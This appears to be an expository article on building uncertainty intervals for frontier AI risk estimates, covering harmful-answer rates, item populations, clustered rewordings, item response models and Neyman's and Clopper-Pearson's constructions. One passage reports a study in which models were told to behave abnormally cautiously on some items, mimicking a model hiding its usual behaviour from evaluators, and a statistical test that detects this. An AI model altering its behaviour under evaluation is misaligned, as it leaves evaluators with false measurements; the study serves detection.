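# Uncertainty intervals for frontier AI risk estimates without prior distributions

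## Risk parameters, intervals and prior distributions

An uncertainty interval is a range of values that an evaluator calculates from data for a quantity that nobody can observe directly. Evaluators of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems of their day) need these intervals because every test is finite. A laboratory can count a model's harmful answers to a few hundred prompts, but a release decision depends on how often the model would answer harmfully across all the prompts that those few hundred represent. Bayesian methods calculate an interval for that rate by combining the test results with a prior distribution, which is a probability distribution that describes what the evaluator believed before testing. Confidence methods and fiducial methods, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1930s, calculate an interval without a prior distribution.

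### Four risk parameters

A risk parameter is an unknown fixed number that describes a model's capability or harm. The simplest is the harmful-answer rate, the share of prompts of a given kind that draw a harmful answer. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, for example, Kaur (2026) works out what a test of 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, can reveal about a rate of one in a thousand.

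Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a test such as the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of biological knowledge. After testing, it remains unknown only if the questions represent a larger set of possible questions, or if the model's answers vary from run to run. Otherwise, the test score gives the accuracy exactly.

The task time horizon measures an AI model's capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the evaluation organisation METR, proposed the 50% version, which is how long humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by timing human experts on each task, fitting a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*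 gives an estimate of around 2 hours and 17 minutes for an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.

Human uplift is the extra success that a model gives a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with model access completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Dividing the success rate with models by the rate without them gives a risk ratio of 0.79, where a value above 1 would mean that the models helped.

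The 0.79 is an estimate computed from the people who took part. The parameter is the ratio of the two groups' underlying probabilities of success, and it would stay the same if the trial were repeated with other novices and gave a different count. A sampling model connects the two through assumptions about how the data depend on the parameter and chance. The usual model here assumes that each participant in a group succeeds independently with the same probability.

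The parameter also needs a careful definition. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends not only on the AI model but also on how testers elicit answers, how they score them, which threat they have in mind and how they sample. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers produces a higher rate for the same model. An interval can express the chance error in estimating whichever rate the test defined, but it does not show whether that was the right rate to estimate. That question is closer to the subject of *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines when attack success rates qualify as measurements of safety at all.

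### Three harmful answers in fifty prompts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 prompts and 3 of the answers are harmful. The parameter is the unknown rate of harmful answers, θ, and its estimate is 3/50, or 6%. If the 50 answers are independent and each is harmful with probability θ, the probability of exactly 3 harmful answers is 19,600 × θ³(1 − θ)⁴⁷, where 19,600 is the number of ways to choose 3 prompts out of 50. This formula gives the probability of the data for a given rate, but the evaluator wants to infer the rate from the data.

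A Bayesian can state the probability that θ lies in a given range, but must first choose a prior distribution, which is a probability distribution assigned to θ before the data are seen. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the formula above and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The result is the posterior distribution, and a 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of it. With a flat prior, which treats all rates between 0 and 1 as equally probable, the interval runs from 2.2% to 16.2%. The Bayesian can then say that the rate lies in this range with probability 95%, given the prior and the sampling model. Reid notes in *Distributions for Parameters* that, because the data are fixed in such a statement, its probability comes essentially from the prior.

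A confidence interval comes from a rule that assigns a range to every count the test could produce, from 0 to 50. The rule's coverage is the proportion of repeated tests in which the range contains the true rate. The rule yields 95% confidence intervals if its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate is. One standard rule assigns the range 1.3% to 16.5% to a result of 3 in 50.

The 95% confidence level describes the rule over all its uses. It does not give the probability that the true rate lies between 1.3% and 16.5%. Reid compares it to a warranty from the statistician. Suppose the true rate is 1%. In about 98.6% of repetitions, the model gives 0, 1 or 2 harmful answers, and the rule produces a range that includes 1%. In the other 1.4%, the model gives 3 or more, and the range excludes the true rate. An evaluator who had just counted 3 harmful answers would then have a range that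 excludes the true rate, with no way of knowing it.

Fisher (1930), in *Inverse Probability*, interpreted limits of this sort as a probability statement about the parameter itself that holds without any assumption about a prior. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, derived them by nearly the same calculation but interpreted them as a guarantee about how often a rule for making assertions leads to error.

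The economist and statistician A. L. Bowley, opening the discussion of Neyman's paper, asked whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". He objected that the calculation shows only that either the proportion lies within the limits or an improbable event has occurred, and that to weigh those two possibilities one must still judge which proportions were likely to begin with. He was right that the method does not give the probability that the proportion lies within the limits. A regulator who applies one rule to hundreds of evaluations can still make good use of a bound on how often the rule errs, but someone deciding about a single model has more reason to share Bowley's concern.

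A probability with a frequency meaning needs a reference population, the set of actual or imagined repetitions in which the probability is a frequency. Fisher closed his paper with a comparison that also applies to the 50 prompts. For the credible interval, many models are drawn at random from the prior and each is tested with 50 prompts, but only the tests that gave exactly 3 harmful answers are kept. Of the models in those tests, 95% have rates inside the interval. For the confidence interval, every test is kept, whether on one model or many, and a new range is calculated from each count. At least 95% of these ranges contain the tested model's true rate. The two statements can differ numerically without contradicting each other because they refer to different repetitions.

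### Reasons to do without a prior

Readers of a safety evaluation seldom agree on a prior. The table shows the result of 3 harmful answers in 50 under four illustrative priors. Three are beta distributions, where Beta(a, b) has density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and mean a/(a + b). After 3 harmful and 47 harmless answers, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a Beta(a + 3, b + 47) posterior, so the prior acts much like a record of earlier answers.

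| Prior | Mean rate before the test | 95% credible interval after 3 in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.7% to 5.8% |
| Critic, Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 2.8% to 16.5% |
| Flat on the rate, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2.2% to 16.2% |
| Flat on the logarithm of the rate, from one in a million up to 1 | 7% | 1.3% to 13.7% |

The developer's interval excludes 6%, the proportion of harmful answers in the test. If a regulator required the whole interval to lie below 6%, the developer's analysis would pass and the critic's would fail on the same data. More testing would resolve this disagreement. If 5,000 prompts produced 300 harmful answers, the developer's interval would run from 5.3% to 6.6% and the critic's from 5.4% to 6.7%.

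When a harm is rare, people with different priors can still disagree after any test they are able to run. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of one in a thousand and a rate half as large, after 520 prompts without a harmful answer. This result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77. A critic who gave the higher rate a 90% probability moves to 87%, and a developer who gave it 10% moves to 8%. If the two candidate rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the same result divides the odds on the higher rate by about 14, and the critic drops from 90% to roughly 40%. Priors therefore matter most where the harm is rare, and many of the gravest harms may well be of that kind. A confidence method doesn't supply the missing information either, so its interval is wide, but everyone who accepts the sampling model gets the same interval.

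Fisher rejected the flat prior as a neutral way to resolve the disagreement. He called it as arbitrary as any other choice, because a prior that is flat for one way of writing the parameter is not flat for another. The last two rows of the table show the effect. A prior that is flat on the rate itself gives 99% probability to rates above 1%, which is an odd thing to believe about a model trained to refuse. A prior that is flat on the logarithm of the rate gives such rates a probability of about one third. Both priors could be said to represent ignorance, but their upper limits after the test differ by two and a half percentage points.

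Reid grants that a personal prior can aid a personal decision but finds it less helpful for establishing a scientific consensus. Schweder and Hjort (2016), in *Confidence, likelihood, probability*, observe that Bayesian methods have arguably made little headway in medicine because researchers have wanted to keep personal belief out of the analysis as far as possible. Doing so seems at least as important when a developer evaluates its own product, since the party choosing the prior has a financial interest in the result.

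### What the evaluator still has to assume

An interval computed without a prior still depends on other assumptions. Schweder and Hjort concede that no analysis is free of human judgement: someone chooses the question, the data and the model. The binomial formula for the 50 prompts assumed that the answers were independent and equally likely to be harmful, which can be far from true in AI evaluations. METR finds that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, its GPT-5 agent succeeds every time on about a third of the tasks and fails every time on another third. Six runs of one such task give little more information than a single run. An evaluator who counted them as six independent trials would report an interval too narrow to have its stated 95% coverage.

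Methods without priors also leave out prior knowledge, which is sometimes good. Schweder and Hjort note that when a prior only summarises earlier observations, an analyst can add those observations to the new data and analyse both with the sampling model. Earlier test runs on the same AI model could be included in this way, provided the model and the scoring have not changed since. This does not work for knowledge that never took the form of data, such as the expert judgements that some risk models turn into priors.

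For completion of the core sequence in the uplift trial, Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval on the risk ratio from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Their Bayesian model, fitted after the fact, puts the same ratio at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It also gives a 78% probability that access to the models helped, which a confidence interval cannot provide. The gain in precision should not all be attributed to the prior, because the Bayesian model pools evidence across all five laboratory tasks, whereas the confidence interval uses nine successes on one outcome. A hierarchical model without priors on its main parameters could pool in much the same way. Either model would have to assume that the tasks have enough in common to inform one another.

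The reference population is the assumption evaluators most easily overlook, because it need not appear in the calculation. "At least 95% of repetitions" has no meaning until the evaluator specifies what a repetition would change and what it would keep fixed. A repetition might draw 50 new prompts from the same source, give the model the same 50 prompts again, or bring in a new team of testers with their own ideas. If one team wrote the prompts by hand, they were not drawn at random, and the evaluator has to argue that they can be treated as a sample from a particular population.

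## Choosing the population an evaluation represents

An evaluation consists of individual prompts, questions or tasks, called items. The AI model answers each item and a grader scores the answer. Repeating the evaluation could change any part of this process. The interval has to allow for the chance error that these changes add, and the evaluator can't generalize beyond any part that is kept fixed.

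### What a repetition could change

| What changes on a repetition | What the interval then describes |
|---|---|
| Sampled completions: the model answers the same items again | This model's performance on these items |
| Items: the evaluator draws new items from the same source | Its performance on everything that source could supply |
| Item families: new scenarios replace the old ones, along with all their rewordings | Its performance across scenarios of that kind |
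| Graders: other people or other AI judges score the answers | The score that graders of that kind would give on average |
| Scaffolds: the model runs inside different software for tools, memory and retries | Its performance across set-ups of that kind |
| Training runs: the developer trains a new model by the same method | What the training method tends to produce |

A repetition can change several of these at once. Sampled completions are the easiest to vary, and how much they matter depends on the task. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, run-to-run variation is usually minimal on items with right or wrong answers, because most models answer them the same way every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, reports that AI agents frequently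 reach different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Both could well be true, because an agent's task has many steps and an early mistake can change the outcome.

Graders are harder to vary properly, because running the same AI judge twice measures only that judge's inconsistency. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first will do so both times, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that reliability analysis misses this kind of systematic bias. An evaluator who wants to claim that a harmful-answer rate does not depend on one judge needs several judges. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, states that variation from prompts and annotators is often larger than the differences between the models under comparison.

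*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark result as dependent on the model, the benchmark version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. Evaluators could in principle sample protocols as they sample items, but they rarely have a population of scaffolds to sample from. They have two or three that work well, which is too few to give a good estimate of how much results vary between scaffolds. Reporting each scaffold's result separately therefore seems better than averaging them. For a dangerous capability, the strongest scaffold is probably the one that matters, since a person who wanted to misuse the model would look for it.

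An evaluation for a release decision can usually treat the training run as fixed, because the decision concerns one trained model. A claim that a training method reduces harmful answers concerns all the models that method could produce. One trained model is a sample of one from that population, however many prompts the evaluator gives it.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The choice between fixed and sampled items affects almost every benchmark score. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), in which Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish the two parameters that such a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed items of a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to them.

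An invented example shows how much the two can differ in precision. A benchmark has 100 items, and a model makes 10 attempts at each, all independent. Its probability of success is 0.95 on half of the items and 0.25 on the other half, so its expected score is 60%.

Suppose first that every repetition uses the same 100 items. The score then varies only because of chance in the attempts. A single attempt that succeeds with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging 10 attempts divides this by 10. The variance is 0.95 × 0.05 / 10 = 0.00475 for an easy item and 0.25 × 0.75 / 10 = 0.01875 for a hard one, which gives a mean of 0.01175. The benchmark score averages 100 such items, so its variance is 0.01175 / 100 = 0.0001175. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score, which is 0.0108, or about 1.1 percentage points.

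Now suppose that every repetition draws 100 new items from a large population that is half easy and half hard. One draw might contain 56 easy items and another 47. Each item's probability of success is 0.35 away from the mean of 0.60, so the probabilities have variance 0.35² = 0.1225. Random variation between attempts adds 0.01175, as before. The variance of the score is therefore (0.1225 + 0.01175) / 100 = 0.0013425, and its standard error is about 3.7 points.

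If the model scores 60%, an approximate 95% interval (1.96 standard errors each way) runs from 57.9% to 62.1% for benchmark accuracy and from 52.8% to 67.2% for generalized accuracy. Suppose the items test hazardous knowledge and a developer has promised extra safeguards unless accuracy is clearly below 65%. The developer could skip the safeguards if the promise concerned these 100 items, but not if it concerned hazardous knowledge of this kind in general.

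In practice, the evaluator does not know the probabilities but can estimate them from the data. The spread of the 100 item averages gives the standard error for generalized accuracy, and the variation among the 10 attempts at each item gives the standard error for benchmark accuracy. With only one attempt per item, the evaluator cannot separate variation between items from variation between attempts.

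This explains a pattern in NIST's results. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares intervals for some of the models on GPQA-Diamond. A simple and common method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. For benchmark accuracy, this method gave much wider intervals than a valid method that uses repeated trials. The simple method is valid for generalized accuracy, and repeated trials narrowed its intervals. In the invented example, the simple method with one attempt per item would give a standard error of 4.9 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, whose true standard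 error is 3.4 points.

The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from a generalized linear mixed model. In a basic version, the log-odds that an AI model answers an item correctly equal the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Abilities are fixed unknown numbers, and difficulties are random draws from a normal distribution whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. Averaging the probability of success over that distribution gives generalized accuracy. NIST finds that the mixed model and the regression-free method produce similar point estimates, and that the mixed model is more precise when its assumptions fit. The extra precision comes from those assumptions, so the narrower interval may have less than its stated coverage if difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution.

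In the NIST setting, the distribution of difficulties describes a population of items, and the analyst can compare it with the results on many items. It may look like a prior distribution, and Stanford AIMS Lab does describe a model with random effects as a Bayesian hierarchical model, but the analyst doesn't have to assign a distribution to the risk parameter, which is generalized accuracy. The mixed model can therefore yield an approximate confidence interval, provided that the items behave like draws from a population.

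NIST also notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. When both models were tested on the same items, an overlap between their separate intervals does not show that the difference is insignificant. Suppose a second model succeeds with probability 0.98 on the easy items in the example and 0.28 on the hard ones. Its accuracy is 63%, and its interval for generalized accuracy overlaps heavily with the first model's. But its advantage is 3 points on every item, so drawing more easy items raises both scores equally and leaves the difference unchanged. The standard error of the difference is only about 1.5 points. If the second model's advantage varied from item to item, the difference would depend on which items were drawn, and a difference on these 100 items might not extend to new ones.

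### Variation between items and within them

The example also shows how to divide a fixed number of answers between new items and repeated attempts. One answer to a randomly drawn item has variance 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Of this, 0.1225 lies between items, because some are harder than others, and 0.1175 lies within items, because the model can get the same item right on one attempt and wrong on another. More attempts per item reduce only the error from the within-item part, so even with unlimited attempts, 100 items would leave a standard error of 3.5 points for generalized accuracy. Using the same 1,000 answers on 1,000 different items would reduce it to about 1.5 points. For benchmark accuracy, only more attempts at the existing items reduce the error.

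NIST's mixed models estimate this split from real data. A set of the tested models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. "Penguins in a Table" has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies" has arguments that models must judge as logically valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on each penguin question, but the penguin questions differed more from one another. An evaluator interested in generalized accuracy would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the penguin task and from repeated attempts on the fallacy task.

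The split also matters for the harm itself. Researchers at Princeton University contrast an agent that fails on a fixed, identifiable subset of tasks with one that fails on different tasks each run, and note that only the fixed subset permits targeted mitigation. The risk to a user can also differ between two models with the same average rate of harmful answers, say 6%. One model might always answer the same 6% of prompts harmfully and never the rest, while the other has a 6% chance of answering any prompt harmfully. If a user sends one randomly chosen prompt ten times, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 6% with the first model and 46% with the second.

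### A thousand variants of twenty prompts

Evaluators often enlarge a test by rewording its prompts. An AI system can turn 20 harmful requests into 1,000 variants in minutes, but those variants are not 1,000 independent trials. If a model refuses one wording of a request for help forging a passport, it will probably refuse most of the others.

Let n be the number of original prompts, m the number of variants of each, and ρ the correlation between two answers to variants of the same prompt. Answers to different prompts are independent. If all nm answers were independent, their average would have variance v/(nm), where v is the variance of one answer. But each answer also correlates with the m − 1 others in its group, and every one of those pairings adds ρv to the variance of the total. The variance of the average becomes

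v/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

With 20 prompts and 50 variants of each, a correlation of 0.5 between answers to variants of the same prompt gives a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 39 independent ones. They are equivalent to about 170 at a correlation of 0.1 and about 22 at 0.9. Once each prompt has many variants, adding more barely helps, because with 20 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 the effective sample size can never exceed 40. If 60 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, the 6% rate has a standard error of about 0.75 percentage points when all the answers are treated as independent, but 3.8 points when the correlation is 0.5.

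The formula also applies to the 10 attempts per item in the earlier example. The correlation there is the share of variance between items, 0.1225 / 0.24 = 0.51, and the design effect is about 5.6. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would get a standard error of 1.5 points, which is too large for benchmark accuracy and much too small for generalized accuracy.

An evaluator can allow for clustering without estimating ρ. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, use a clustered bootstrap, which imitates repeating the evaluation by resampling its data. It draws 20 prompts at random with replacement from the original 20, keeps every variant of each prompt drawn, and recalculates the harmful-answer rate. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates forms an approximate interval. With only 20 prompts the approximation can be poor, and it fails completely if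 no variant of any prompt produced a harmful answer, because every draw then gives a rate of zero.

Items can be related in ways other than rewording. To estimate uncertainty, *MS-Exam-Gen* (2026), which covers a benchmark on brain imaging in multiple sclerosis, resamples the 16 batches in which its items were constructed and then the items within them. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) uses a mixed model with a random effect for each professional practice behind a group of questions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) does the same for each prompt, because its prompts recur across runs and test conditions. The right level for grouping depends on what the evaluator would change when repeating the evaluation. If a repetition would use new batches, the batches are the clusters, and *MS-Exam-Gen* has only 16.

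Results across a whole body of evidence can cluster in the same way. In Costa's audit of public evidence on AI progress, 52 of 71 quantitative results came from one METR programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, so their errors may be correlated, and Costa does not count them as independent replications. By his measure of concentration, the 71 results are equivalent to evidence from fewer than two equally represented sources.

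### Whether benchmark items are a random sample

The discussion of generalized accuracy so far assumes that the items, or at least the item families, are random draws from a population. This is seldom literally true. A survey statistician can draw a random sample from a list of households, but nobody has a list of all difficult science questions or all harmful requests. In most benchmarks, the developers instead choose items by judgement. Neyman's 1934 paper called this purposive selection and contrasted it with random sampling within strata.

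In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a version with more chemistry would have produced lower scores. The description "difficult science questions" doesn't determine how much chemistry to include. Matching questions on their labelled difficulty wouldn't solve the problem, because the writers' labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Safety benchmarks are also selective by design. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes its items as adversarial, so the rate of harmful answers on such a benchmark is not the rate among ordinary requests.

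Jo and Wilson accept treating the questions in a benchmark as independent draws from some implicit distribution, but they object to treating the wordings that way. Each question usually has one wording, and the same people or the same pipeline produced all of them, so any quirk of style affects the whole benchmark. Adding reworded variants only partly helps, because Jo and Wilson have to assume that the effects of rewording average to zero across natural wordings, and a program that generates variants can only approximate how people write.

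Real usage offers a better-defined population. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) explains a method in which a developer collects user prompts and treats them as independent draws from the distribution of prompts that future users will send. The developer can make the draws random by selecting prompts at random from a log, although future users may differ from past ones. This method suits harms that occur in everyday use, but it's less useful for rare and deliberate misuse, which a random sample may not contain.

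Random sampling is also possible when the evaluator can define the whole population. For example, 200 harmful goals, 30 disguises and 10 languages make 60,000 combinations, and a random number generator can pick 500 of them. Because the sample is random, an interval for the harmful-answer rate over all 60,000 doesn't require assuming that the 500 are representative. But the interval applies only to attacks on that list, and someone still had to choose the goals and disguises.

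For an ordinary benchmark, the most defensible population may be the items that the same authors would have produced by the same process. Princeton University's comment on the draft NIST guidance similarly refers to variation from "hypothetical sampling of test items". An interval for this population shows how much the score could have changed with another set of items from those authors, but not with items from different authors. An evaluator can check whether the choice of authors matters by asking a second team to write items to the same specification. If the two teams' results differ by more than sampling of items would explain, the teams are clusters as well, and the interval from one team is too narrow for any claim about the specification as a whole.

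### Whether a theory of capability has to come first

Jo and Wilson argue that a random sample would not be enough, because evaluators must first say what a score is supposed to measure. A benchmark result is evidence of capability only under some theory of what capability is. Taking a plain average of the items assumes one such theory, classical test theory, in which a score equals a true score plus random error and each item counts equally. In another, the chance of success depends on an underlying ability and is higher on easy items than on hard ones. Others divide capability into separate skills, some of which may depend on others.

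One study applied four theories of capability to seven open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question. Rankings by average accuracy and by underlying ability were generally consistent. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and its estimated ability was lower on sarcasm because those questions were easier. The two theories that break capability into skills also gave different estimates. The models' estimated social reasoning was markedly higher when failures on some tasks could be attributed to a separate skill for world knowledge. An interval around any one of these estimates would not account for the differences between theories.

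The argument is strongest for conclusions about capability, such as whether a model understands enough virology to help a novice. It is weaker for a harmful-answer rate over a defined set of requests. That rate is meaningful whether or not the model has any underlying "harmfulness", just as an accident rate is meaningful without a theory of careless driving. The rate still needs a careful definition, as Kaur points out. Jo and Wilson would likely regard that definition as a modest theory too, and they do not claim that any one theory is best. They recommend that evaluators state what a higher score means and which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed, and that they check whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories.

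### Item response models

Item response models turn the theory of underlying ability into equations. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the probability that model m passes item j is

1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ))).

Here θₘ is the model's ability and bⱼ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model passes half the time. The item's discrimination, aⱼ, controls how sharply the probability of passing rises around that point. They fitted this equation to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a pass on the harmful-request benchmarks.

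An evaluator with good estimates of the items can compare models that took different items and choose the most informative items for each model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that roughly ten such items were enough to recover the full score on several individual benchmarks. Some evidence also supports a single scale, at least within a benchmark. *Zipbench* (2026) reports that on each of four well-known benchmarks, one ordering of the items from easy to hard was consistent with the results of 20 models.

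It is difficult to estimate the items well because AI benchmarks have many items and few models, whereas human tests have thousands of test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated data with known item and capability values, taken from six widely used benchmarks, and ran four estimation tools across 18,000 conditions. The classical tools could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The tools that scaled could give unreliable item estimates and rankings when there were few models or the models' capabilities were not normally distributed. Real sets of AI models can easily have both problems, since they often contain several closely related models from a few developers.

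Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found this instability when they split their models into two halves, fitted the equation to each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept their discrimination in the other. The items retained only 28% of it on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests. Placing prior distributions on the item parameters raised these figures to 68% and 76%. This remedy is awkward for anyone who wants an interval without priors. The added priors are on the item parameters rather than on a harmful-answer rate, but they influence every ability estimate, and the ability estimates also use their own prior.

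The same analysis is evidence against using a single score for safety. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on HarmBench tended to do worse at answering harmless requests that merely look harmful. An average over the eight benchmarks would therefore depend heavily on how many of each kind it included. These results are compatible with *Zipbench*, because a single scale can fit the items within each benchmark even when different benchmarks measure different things.

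Explicit modelling can still be useful when the evaluator does not rely on it for the interval. NIST notes that estimates of item difficulty can flag questions that may be faulty, and that mixed models allow some checks of their own assumptions. A plain average does not allow such checks. Item response models can also reveal inconsistent results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to act with maximum caution on only some of the items, as a model might if it were hiding its usual behaviour from evaluators. A test for improbable patterns of passes and failures detected at least 80% of these cases, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models.

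Estimating a harm rate requires different items from these diagnostic uses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which every model got the same result, because those items can't be used to distinguish the models. But a prompt that every model refuses still counts towards a harmful-answer rate. If a model answers 4 of 100 prompts harmfully and the evaluator drops 20 that every model refuses, the measured rate rises from 4% to 5% even though the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who wants a harm rate should therefore calculate it from the full set of items, treating related items as clusters, and use the item response model only to check the data.

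## Building a confidence interval from evaluation counts

After deciding which population the items represent, an evaluator must turn the count of harmful answers into an interval. *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (Neyman, 1937) describes a general way to do this. Neyman set Bayes' theorem aside because most parameters are fixed unknown numbers, to which a probability that describes frequencies does not apply, and because even when a parameter does vary at random, its distribution is usually unknown. He did not think a flat prior solved the problem, since the resulting probabilities need not match any actual frequency.

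### Neyman's construction

For the test of 50 independent prompts, the evaluator starts with a candidate rate, say 10%, and calculates the probability of each count of harmful answers if that were the true rate. A count is surprisingly high if the probability of that count or a higher one is below 2.5%, and surprisingly low if the probability of that count or a lower one is below 2.5%. At a rate of 10%, the probability of 10 or more harmful answers is 2.45% and the probability of none is 0.5%, so the unsurprising counts run from 1 to 9. Neyman called such a set the region of acceptance. The evaluator finds this set for every possible rate, runs the test, and keeps every rate whose set includes the observed count.

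| If the true rate were | Unsurprising counts | Their total probability | Do they include 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 to 2 | 98.6% | No |
| 6% | 0 to 7 | 99.1% | Yes |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 97.0% | Yes |
| 15% | 3 to 13 | 97.3% | Yes |
| 20% | 5 to 16 | 96.7% | No |

After 3 harmful answers, the evaluator keeps rates of 6%, 10% and 15% and drops 1% and 20%. If the evaluator checks all possible rates, those from 1.3% to 16.5% remain.

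If the true rate is θ₀, the final range contains it exactly when the observed count is in the set for θ₀, because that is the condition for keeping a rate. The evaluator chose that set so that, when θ₀ is the true rate, the count falls in it with probability at least 95%. The range therefore contains θ₀ with probability at least 95%. This argument holds for every value of θ₀ without assigning a probability to any of them, so it needs no prior. It does assume that the binomial formula gives the correct probabilities for the counts.

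The repetitions can involve different tests. Neyman imagined a statistician who works on a thousand different problems, each with its own parameter and sampling model. If every interval comes from a valid 95% rule, about 95% of the intervals will contain their parameters. He compared the person who designs the rule to the organiser of a game of chance in which the bank has the same probability of winning however the gamblers bet. The unknown parameter corresponds to the gambler's bet, which the bank doesn't control.

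The evaluator can choose the sets in different ways, which can give different intervals from the same data. Coverage alone does not make a choice sensible. In one of Neyman's examples, a statistician observes two numbers drawn uniformly between zero and an unknown maximum. For each candidate maximum, the statistician could accept any pair in which both numbers exceed about 2.5% of it, which happens 95% of the time if that candidate is the true maximum. But if one number is less than 2.5% of the other, the statistician cannot accept the pair for any candidate and so has no interval. Neyman therefore required that every possible result belong to the set of at least one parameter value.

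### Three intervals for 3 harmful answers in 50

The most familiar interval uses the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results follows an approximately normal distribution. With an observed rate p̂ in n answers, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 3 harmful answers in 50, p̂ is 0.06 and the standard error is 0.0336, so the 95% normal interval runs from −0.6% to 12.6%. A rate can't be negative, and it can't be zero once the model has given a harmful answer. The upper limit is a more serious problem because it looks reasonable but is too low. The formula calculates the standard error as if the true rate were 6%. If the true rate were 14%, the standard error would be 4.9 points instead of 3.4, and an observed rate of 6% would be only 1.6 standard errors below it. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of 14%, which the interval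 excludes.

Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, corrects this by calculating the standard error separately for each candidate rate. It keeps every θ for which p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the limits. With z = 1.96, they are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± (z/(2n)) × √(4np̂(1 − p̂) + z²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 3 in 50, Wilson's method gives an interval of 2.1% to 16.2%. The interval extends further above 6% than below it because a true rate somewhat above 6% is more likely to produce a count of 3 than a rate equally far below. Wilson's method is in effect Neyman's construction with a normal approximation instead of exact probabilities.

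Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, calculated the interval from exact binomial probabilities. Their lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more harmful answers would have a 2.5% probability, and their upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would. The table above uses this method, which gives 1.3% to 16.5%. Clopper and Pearson published charts for reading off the limits and planning the sample size. Software now calculates the limits from the beta distribution, taking the lower limit as the 2.5% point of Beta(3, 48) and the upper limit as the 97.5% point of Beta(4, 47).

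### Why exact intervals are conservative

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval exact because it uses exact probabilities, but its coverage is usually above 95%. Counts are whole numbers, so the evaluator can't adjust the accepted set finely enough to reach exactly 95%. At a true rate of 10%, the counts from 1 to 9 have a total probability of 97.0%. Removing 1 would lower this to 94.2%, and removing 9 would lower it to 93.7%, so both counts have to stay to guarantee at least 95%. Neyman's treatment assumed continuous measurements, for which a set can have a probability of exactly 95%.

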